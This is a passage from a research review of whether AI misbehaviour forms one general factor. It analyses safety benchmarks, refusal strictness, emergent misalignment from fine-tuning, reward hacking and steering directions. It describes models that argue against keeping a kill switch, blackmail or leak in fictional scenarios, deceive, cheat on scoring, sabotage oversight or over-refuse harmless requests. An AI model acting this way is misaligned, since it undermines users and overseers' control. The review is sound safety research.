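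They call the factor structure robust because several statistics agree. But most of those statistics follow from the average correlation:

first component's share of the variance ≥ (1 + 36 × .54) / 37 ≈ 55%

Cronbach's alpha ≈ (37 × .54) / (1 + 36 × .54) ≈ .98

The reported Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency among a set of indicators, was .978. The statistics all show that models which do well on one behaviour do well on most others. This finding is well supported for these 24 models, though a halo effect in the judge could account for part of it.

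Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached the same conclusion about refusals alone. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm, and had another model judge whether each answer was safe. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they describe as borderline.

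Zhang and colleagues infer that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. A factor across models can't show this, because it describes how models differ from one another, not what happens inside them. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on models' internal activity in which a single direction controlled refusals, which is much better evidence for a mechanism. Differences between versions of one model can have a different structure from differences between models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares versions of each of three models and reports a three-factor solution for 19 traits. These traits don't include harm refusal, because the researchers classed it as a safety behaviour rather than a personality trait.

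### The case for several factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Five contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Health-ORSC covers risky questions about health.

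The researchers first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with a formula from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics:

probability of a good answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a measures how sharply a question separates better models from worse ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering well. The factor analysis then used the eight abilities of the 134 models with a valid score on every question.

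One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted very badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit) of .32, where values below .06 count as close fit. The exact number of factors is less certain. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and no solution reached close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion.

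The factors also line up with how the researchers scored the answers:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

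AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, like HarmBench, but it groups with the health questions. A model that refuses in unusual words could score badly on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC because the phrase search misses its refusals. Some of the separation between refusal strictness and contextual harm, which correlate at .65, may therefore come from the scoring method. The near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness (.01) is harder to explain this way. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help, although the judge's overall impression of a model could then affect all its scores (a halo effect) and inflate the correlations between factors.

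Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether even one benchmark measures a single thing. They started with four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had 398 usable prompts and scores for 81 models. Its prompts include direct harmful requests, harmful requests placed in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

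The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and a model with a separate dimension for each type of prompt gave them 77% (converted from the published log-losses of .322 and .258). Without the copyright prompts, separating the other two types raised the probability by only about one percentage point, from 75% to 76%, so much of the extra structure comes from copyright. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training.

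The three dimensions correlated between .45 and .79, so they could still share a higher-order general factor. The audit shows that a HarmBench score mixes several dimensions, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing two models by that score, but it doesn't show that the dimensions are unrelated.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In R-Judge, a model labels records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Among seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge (rank correlation −.64), which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +.02.

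A principal component analysis of these three benchmarks and two knowledge tests gave a first component with 40.8% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor in the larger study. Parallel analysis kept no factors, because random data with five indicators and 18 models can give a first component with about 44%. With ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations, the share rose to 48.7%, and AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction from the other indicators. Wang and colleagues make no claim about factors. R-Judge is also a poor indicator of misbehaviour, because it measures how well a model recognises danger, and a model that does this well may still act harmfully.

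### Refusal strictness as a response style

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks, which correlate .10 on average. The five that test harmful requests correlate .57 on average, close to the .54 that Petrova and Burden found. Had Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only those five, the first component would have captured at least (1 + 4 × .57) / 5 ≈ 66% of the variance, and they might well have reported a general safety factor.

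OR-Bench-Hard is one reason for the drop. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so good performance on OR-Bench-Hard correlated between −.67 and −.77 with good performance on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. These negative correlations are compatible with a single factor, because reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard would make its loading positive and leave the number of factors unchanged. However, "safety" is a poor name for the factor, since models at the high end are worse at answering harmless requests, which a safe and useful model should do.

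Refusal strictness resembles acquiescence in questionnaires. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, and another refuses 85% and 10%. The first looks safer on every benchmark of harmful requests, whether about drugs, weapons or fraud, but the second is much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A general readiness to refuse could produce a strong factor by itself, as it could among the EMERGE behaviours for which a refusal counts as good conduct.

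Harmless requests can balance a benchmark, much as reversed statements balance a questionnaire. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an average correlation of −.18 among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as originally scored, and .78 after reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores. They treat the reversed version as the coherent one, which is right for measuring strictness. The original scoring is better for measuring whether a model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because strictness then largely cancels out.

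MultiJail has no such balance. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how harmful its 315 English prompts looked, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of these was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing even these prompts counted as safe, so the single factor in those data could mostly reflect how readily models refuse.

R-Judge's headline score similarly rewards answering "unsafe" too often. It is the F1 score for that label, which ignores harmless records that a model labels correctly. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score .690, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

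The comparison with acquiescence has limits. Agreeing with a questionnaire statement harms nobody, whereas a model that refuses to help build a weapon may have prevented harm, even if it would also have refused to help with a school chemistry project. The correlations with OR-Bench-Hard also leave between 41% and 55% of the variance in refusing harmful requests unexplained. Among 17 of the models in the agent study, safety on AgentHarm was unrelated to refusing harmless prompts on another test, XSTest. This result is weak because all but two of the models refused 15% or fewer of the harmless prompts, so their scores varied little.

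Strictness may also contribute to the factor that Petrova and Burden found, since their benchmark doesn't separately measure whether models refuse harmless requests. In many scenarios, a good model withholds something requested by the user or in the system prompt. Behaviours of this kind have high loadings, with .96 for refusing to take part in deception, .90 for resisting gradually escalating requests and .89 for not flattering users. Behaviours in which a good model defers to people have lower loadings, such as .47 for accepting valid corrections and .43 for following the right instructions when they conflict.

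A ceiling effect could explain part of that difference. Every model scored at least 4.2 out of 5 on accepting corrections, and an indicator on which models barely differ tends to correlate weakly with others. The judge's top score also required the model to remain helpful, so models that refused everything should not have received it. Adding a few dozen harmless requests to the benchmark would show how much strictness matters.

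### The scoring direction of self-preservation

Of the 37 behaviours, only self-preservation had a negative loading (−.113). Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour, and suggest that self-preservation may need targeted training.

The published scoring guide implies the opposite. In its example, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed. A score of 5 means the model clearly supports keeping human control, and a score of 1 means it argues against keeping it. With that scoring, a negative loading means that models with better conduct overall did slightly worse on self-preservation. The paper's reading would be right only if the scores for this behaviour had been reversed before the analysis.

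The correlation of −.113 is too small to support either reading. With 24 independent models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.49 to .30, and a correlation has to reach about .40 in either direction to be statistically significant. Even the most negative correlation in the matrix, −.26 between self-preservation and rejecting harmful system prompts, falls well short of that.

The safest conclusion is that self-preservation has little measurable relation to the factor. If so, a developer would learn almost nothing from the general score about whether a model resists shutdown.

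### Few models and fewer developers

In most research on dark traits, people far outnumber indicators, but Petrova and Burden had 37 indicators and only 24 models. Once they standardised each behaviour to a mean of zero, any model's score on it could be calculated from the other 23, so the correlation matrix could have at most 23 independent dimensions. At least 14 of its 37 eigenvalues must therefore be zero, however the models behave. This means the matrix has no inverse, which rules out standard tests of whether the data suit factor analysis, as they acknowledge.

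This shortage of models did not create the large first component, because the random data in parallel analysis have the same shape and their largest eigenvalue is far below 22.28. But it would make a second factor very hard to detect. Robustness to attacks, for example, covers only three behaviours. Even if those three correlated perfectly with one another and with nothing else, their eigenvalue would be 3, below the cut-off of 5.34. A separate cut-off for the second component would be somewhat lower, but probably still above 3.

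Robustness seems to behave differently. Its three behaviours loaded .80, .49 and .43 on the factor. Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but averaged only 3.92 on robustness, while OpenAI's averaged 4.43. Parallel analysis of the 24 models kept one factor, but this does not rule out smaller ones.

The 24 models are also not fully independent, because companies reuse data and training methods, which tends to make models from the same developer similar. Six developers each supplied at least three of the models. Among the models from those six, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in published overall scores, compared with about 25% if the models were assigned to developers at random. After the usual correction for clustered data, all 24 models provide about as much information about an average as ten independent models would. With ten independent models,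 a single correlation of .54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.14 to .87.

The MultiJail sample is weaker still. Its 61 "model configurations" are 16 models, nearly all of them run at several randomness settings, up to four each. The settings made almost no difference to a model's estimated safety (intraclass correlation .997), so counting each configuration as a separate case overstates the sample size. All 16 models came from five companies. Some of xAI's Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to as many as 28% of the prompts, while no other company's exceeded 12%. The difference between Grok and the other models could account for much of the first factor.

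Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names. In the agent study, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −.22 to +.39 depending on which developer was left out. The original correlation of −.64 was also unremarkable. A quarter of random sets of seven models from the larger sample gave correlations of at least .50 in either direction, about as many as would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

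The developer can also affect how a test works. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability and found 13 prompts on which the two companies' models still differed, a failure of measurement invariance. When they scored the three types of prompt separately, only one such prompt remained, so the overall score had apparently combined different strengths. But the comparison included just 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, so real differences on particular subjects remain possible.

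Dependence between models could also explain the general factor. Suppose that a company's overall effort on safety accounts for 54% of the variance in every behaviour and that everything else is independent. Every correlation will then be .54, even if no model has anything like a general disposition. Companies that spend heavily on honesty training presumably also spend heavily on preventing manipulation. Petrova and Burden raise this possibility themselves. Comparing models from the same company would test it, but three or four models per company are far too few.

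### Capability as a common cause

A model may also behave better because it is more capable. A model has to follow a long conversation to notice that a user is slowly leading it towards something harmful. Scores on Petrova and Burden's factor correlated at .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, across 19 of the models.

The effect on the correlations is easy to estimate. If two behaviours each load .8 on the factor, they correlate .8 × .8 = .64. If capability is related to them only through the factor, each correlates .8 × .72 = .576 with capability. Holding capability constant gives

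(.64 − .576²) / (1 − .576²) ≈ .46

Accounting for capability reduces the correlation between the two behaviours by more than a quarter but doesn't eliminate it. With only 19 models, the true correlation between the factor and capability could plausibly be anywhere from .39 to .88, which would leave a correlation between the two behaviours of .60 or .29 respectively. "General alignment" is therefore unlikely to be just a new name for capability, an error known as the jangle fallacy.

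Adjusting for capability may also remove some of the effect of safety training, because the richest developers can afford both more capable models and more of that training. The adjustment could also leave in some of the effect of capability, because the index may not measure the particular skills that help a model behave well in long conversations.

The relation between capability and good conduct also depends on the test. In the agent study, Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across the original models, capability had a rank correlation of +.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −.16. Among five Anthropic models, the more capable ones tended to avoid blackmail and leaks more often (+.71),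 while among four Mistral models, the more capable ones avoided them less often, without exception (−1.00). These samples are too small to establish a pattern for either company, but the results show no sign of a fixed relation that researchers could subtract.

Weak models can look safe on AgentHarm, which gives a good safety score to an agent that attempts a harmful task and can't complete it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge. A benchmark that rewards failure at harmful tasks will correlate negatively with one that requires understanding, whatever the models' dispositions.

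Capability seems to form a general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed test scores from 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance. This is close to the 60.2% for alignment but comes from far more models, though many were variants of one another. An earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors, so the number of factors has depended on the sample and the tests in capability research too.

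Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor reflects something like intelligence or only achievement (how much a model has learned). Similarly, a high alignment score could come from a general disposition to behave well or from extensive training on many separate kinds of good conduct. A joint factor analysis of alignment and capability tests on the same models could at least show whether alignment forms a factor separate from capability. It would need many more than 24 models, ideally including some that are equally capable but had very different safety training.

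## Whether fine-tuning moves all kinds of misbehaviour together

Released models differ in developer, capability and training, so it is hard to infer causes from the correlations among their scores. Fine-tuning avoids much of this problem because a researcher can copy one model, train the copies on different data and see which behaviours change. Psychologists can't do this with people, and they have rarely managed to change one dark trait and track the others.

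Research on emergent misalignment began with an experiment described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The spread of misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the insecure answers imply about the assistant as well as on the answers themselves.

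Another comparison by Betley and colleagues is evidence against a single factor behind all misbehaviour. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests but misbehaved on ordinary questions. A model's refusal of harmful requests can therefore change separately from how well it otherwise behaves, even though refusal may account for much of the general factor among released models.

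### Differences between models and changes within one

A factor that describes how models differ from each other need not describe what happens when one of them changes. Suppose three models lie in 10%, 30% and 50% of tests, and each flatters users as often as it lies. Lying and flattery then correlate perfectly across the models. But if the developers trained the two behaviours separately, fine-tuning one of these models to lie more could leave its flattery unchanged.

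The opposite can happen too. Suppose four models have these rates:

| Model | Lying | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 30% |

The correlation across these models is zero. But training any one of them to lie could raise both rates by 20 points, if both depend on the same thing inside each model and the models simply started with different rates.

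Petrova and Burden hope that training a model in one kind of good conduct would improve other kinds. Their correlations can't support this, because they compare released models with each other rather than tracking changes within one model.

### The shared component in EMERGE

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They measured the eight EMERGE behaviours before and after training, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

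shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Gemma 4 31B, for instance, already gave deceptive answers about 70% of the time. That rate rose by about 12 percentage points, roughly two fifths of the remaining 30, so its shift on deception was about .42. The average shift across all models and datasets was .23, compared with −.02 for control models trained on good answers, in nearly every case to the same prompts.

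The eight shifts correlated strongly. The first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance and loaded positively on every behaviour. The second explained 9.8% and consisted mainly of deception. The third explained 4.1% and consisted mainly of CBRN risk, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Domingues and colleagues also calculated an effective dimensionality, which is one divided by the sum of the squared variance shares. It would be 8 if all eight components had equal shares and 1 if a single component captured everything. The five smallest components together add only about .001 to the sum, so

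1 / (.775² + .098² + .041² + .001) ≈ 1 / .613 ≈ 1.63

When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels, they got 7.38. The result hardly changed (1.67) when they used plain differences in rates, so the formula for the shift did not create the component.

This is weaker evidence for a general misalignment factor than it seems, because the correlations mostly reflect how strongly each model reacts to fine-tuning. Before calculating them, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shift on each behaviour, which removed the differences between datasets. The models differed enormously in how strongly they reacted. Ministral 3 14B shifted by .565 on average and Qwen3.8 27B by .001, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture.

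A made-up case with two models and two datasets shows why this matters:

| Model | Training data | Shift in lying | Shift in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreactive | A or B | 0 | 0 |
| Reactive | A | .8 | .2 |
| Reactive | B | .2 | .8 |

Lying and flattery correlate at .47 after each dataset's average is subtracted. But within the reactive model, the dataset that increases lying more increases flattery less. A developer would therefore learn little from the .47 correlation about whether training against lying would also reduce flattery.

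The component shows that one dataset tends to move several behaviours at once in a model that reacts to it. If dataset A had raised only lying and dataset B only flattery, lying and flattery would have had zero correlation. But the component doesn't show that the behaviours move in the same proportions whatever the training data. Subtracting each model's average instead of each dataset's would come much closer to testing that, and it would need no new experiments because every model was trained on every dataset.

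The component probably reflects more than a drop in refusals. Refusing counts as good conduct for four of the behaviours, which make up half of the test questions. In Ministral, these four got worse by 46 percentage points on average. If lost refusals had caused all of this, the overall refusal rate should have dropped by about 23 points, but it dropped by 6.

### Models with the same rate and different profiles

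Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate, often from the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than .20 on at least one of the EMERGE behaviours. The median of each pair's largest difference was .28, compared with about .07 when the same model was measured twice on different samples of questions.

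This is compatible with a strong first component. Suppose shifts on each behaviour have a standard deviation of .25, and two fine-tuned models match exactly on a component that accounts for 77.5% of the variance. The other 22.5% still gives them a typical difference of .25 × √(2 × .225) ≈ .17 on each behaviour. With eight behaviours, the largest difference will usually exceed .20. A single rate is therefore a decent measure of how badly training has gone wrong overall, but it predicts individual behaviours poorly.

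Deception accounted for 63% of the largest disagreements. Some of its independence from the other behaviours may come from poor measurement, because the automated judges agreed with the human annotator less on deception and CBRN risk than on anything else (kappa was .30 for CBRN risk with either judge). The shifts on CBRN risk were also small in every model, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Poor measurement does not easily explain the result for Gemma 4 31B, whose deception shift was .425 while no other behaviour shifted by more than .07. Both judges gave this model the same average shift, about two thirds of which came from deception.

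### Training models on dark-trait questionnaires

Lulla and colleagues tried to induce the dark traits one at a time. They fine-tuned seven models on questionnaires for Machiavellianism (36 statements), narcissism (40) and psychopathy (up to 64), with the darkest possible answer to every statement. They reworded statements so that the darkest answer was "strongly agree" for half of them and "strongly disagree" for the rest, which kept the models from just learning to agree. They also combined the three sets, and made "light" versions of all four with the answers reversed. That gave eight versions of each model, or 56 in total.

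The test was the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training questionnaires. Subtracting the original models' scores gives these gains on its five-point scale:

| Training | Machiavellianism (started at 2.73) | Narcissism (2.65) | Psychopathy (2.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissistic | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathic | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |
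| All three | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.41 |

Machiavellian training raised psychopathy by .28 more than psychopathic training did. That difference is only about one standard error, so the two may well be equally effective, but nothing suggests that psychopathic training has a special effect on psychopathy. Some training sets were stronger than others overall, and some scales were easier to move. After allowing for both, training on a trait raised that trait by an extra .05 for Machiavellianism, .04 for psychopathy and .22 for narcissism. Almost all of the effect was general, though narcissism was slightly separate from the other two traits, as it is in people.

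The light models averaged 1.89 over the three scales, compared with 2.51 for the original models. (Lulla and colleagues give the second figure as 2.73, but that is the original models' score for Machiavellianism alone.)

A common core would explain this pattern, because training on any dark questionnaire would strengthen the same disposition, which every scale reflects. But the models might also have learned something much cruder, such as a habit of giving the bad answer, or their answers might have become unreliable. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models had overfitted to the short training answers and become poor at following instructions.

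Confusion could account for a good part of the behavioural results. A model that answered at random would endorse harm in 50% of the moral dilemmas where nothing justifies it, and would tell 1.5 lies on average in a task with three chances to lie for profit. The dark models endorsed harm in 40% to 54% of these dilemmas, up from 22%, and told 1.43 to 1.62 lies, up from 1.03. Those changes could just be a drift towards chance. Random answers can't explain the questionnaire scores, which rose past the midpoint of 3 in every case, or the rise in endorsement from 50% to about 70% in dilemmas where harm serves a greater good.

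A habit of picking the worse answer would also explain those results, but it explains the change in cognitive empathy less well. Narcissistic training raised cognitive empathy from 3.62 to 4.16, although understanding others is a good quality. Narcissists in Lulla and colleagues' human sample also claimed more of it. The models seem to have learned something about how narcissists describe themselves, presumably from human writing.

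Alternatively, the scales may barely separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy, as Miller, Vize and colleagues argued. If two scales have nearly the same content, training a model on one also trains it on the other, even if no underlying disposition connects them.

Lulla and colleagues trained models on single traits or on all three in the same direction. Training traits in opposite directions would be a much better test of whether they share a common core. A researcher could train a model to be psychopathic and modest, or narcissistic and kind, and then test it on new statements and in realistic tasks. If the model showed the combination it was trained on, the two traits would not depend on one disposition in that model. If narcissism still rose with psychopathy despite the opposing training, a common core would be much more plausible.

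### Where misbehaviour spreads

If fine-tuning strengthens a single disposition, misbehaviour should appear wherever that disposition matters. The amount can vary between situations, just as a dishonest person has more chances to cheat in some situations than in others. But the situations with the most misbehaviour should be the same whichever dataset caused it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found by contrast that fine-tuned models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the training data. They tested 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the average of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the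 best-performing layer of each model, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, though many other layers gave a similar pattern.

The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers 12 training sets that combine three subjects with four kinds of task, such as giving advice and writing summaries. Misalignment spread most strongly to the same kind of task in other subjects. So where misalignment is worst depends on the training data, which is hard to reconcile with a single disposition with fixed loadings.

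Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, collected the kind of data needed to answer this question, but for good conduct. They trained four models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect of each on 66 values. If a single factor explained the effects, training on any value should move the rest in the same ratios. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that the more similarly a model represented two values internally, the more training on one affected the other (a rank correlation of .45). Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects (.05). This suggests links between particular values, although a general factor could produce part of the .45.

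Some links between behaviours are very regular. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the amount of misbehaviour that spreads from one subject to another follows nearly the same line across model families, sizes and training settings. Ordinary adjustments to the training could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned, but updating only the last three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread.

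That exception shows that narrow misbehaviour is possible. According to the summary in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that narrow misalignment is hard to learn and that general misalignment is more efficient and more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one dataset and found none that let a model learn the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning produces broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, though it can produce either.

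### Cheating in training

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment than deliberately bad advice. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well, and the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this in a realistic training setup became misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication with a simple open-source setup.

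The replication also confirmed that misalignment spreads less when the instructions during training request or allow the cheating, a remedy called inoculation prompting. Betley and colleagues found the same pattern for insecure code that the user had asked for. This is hard to explain if the bad act alone causes the spread.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a more selective effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After learning to cheat on real coding problems, their models showed more deception, hallucination and sabotage of oversight. They still scored 0% for misalignment on the researchers' main set of questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, models trained on synthetic records of tool use misbehaved more as agents but did not score worse on broad measures of misalignment. In both cases,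 a developer who used only the standard questions would have missed the increase in misbehaviour.

Even the broad effect may be less robust than it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to eliminate misalignment almost immediately, but this depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. After the researchers evened these out, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly, and they found no internal signal that reliably accompanied the change.

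### One direction inside the model or several

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers often find one by subtracting a model's average activations during good answers from those during bad answers. They can then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes, or remove the direction and see what changes. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

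Li and colleagues describe two studies from 2025. Soligo and colleagues argued that models that became misaligned through different datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above .8. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they obtained by comparing a model's activations when it was told to be evil with its activations when it was told to be kind. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors.

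Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing each copy's top five with the originals had a large effect:

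| Training | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement. All three datasets consist of bad advice in the same style, which makes a shared mechanism less surprising.

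Li and colleagues tested more varied data. In one Olmo model, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of .77 with the direction from financial advice, but −.04 with the one from insecure code. When they removed the medical-advice direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%, which should not happen if a single direction is behind all emergent misalignment.

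I think Li and colleagues go too far when they also reject the idea of an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil, and reported that only fine-tuning made harmfulness depend on distance from the training data. Under instructions, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged −.08, but it ranged from −.66 in Olmo, nearly the same as after fine-tuning, to +.69 in Gemma.

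Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activation increased most in misaligned models. They then narrowed these to the ten with the strongest effect when used for steering. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

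Steering with different features, however, produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also had different profiles, none of which matched that of any single feature. The researchers had chosen the ten features for their effect on an overall misalignment score, which should have favoured features with general effects. This makes the differences stronger evidence that kinds of misbehaviour can vary separately.

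In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. Since several features can each do this, none is obviously the common cause, though they might all act through something later in the model.

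### What steering would have to show

Steering is an intervention, so it is better evidence about causes than any correlation between benchmark scores. But a direction that can produce many kinds of misbehaviour may not be what normally produces them. Alcohol, for example, makes people slower, clumsier and more talkative, but it doesn't explain why some sober people are clumsier than others.

A direction found from one kind of misbehaviour would support a common cause only if steering along it also changed the other kinds, and in roughly constant proportions. For example, if steering raises illegal advice by 40 percentage points and lying by 20, and fine-tuning works through the same direction, then a dataset that raises illegal advice by 20 points should raise lying by about 10. Wang and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues found differing profiles of misbehaviour, which makes constant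 proportions unlikely for any single direction.

An even more informative test would be to hold a model's activations along the direction constant during fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If the direction is the common cause, the model should still learn to give bad medical advice, but the misbehaviour should not spread to other areas. Holding random directions constant should not prevent the spread. The model must also remain coherent, since a model that produces nonsense can look safe.

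An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes fairly close to testing the first requirement. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty, using a direction from the original model. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, far above the original 56.3%, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Steering towards honesty also improved the model's general conduct, so the two evidently share something in this model. But if both had depended on a single direction, a model that scored higher on honesty than the original should not have kept half of its misalignment.
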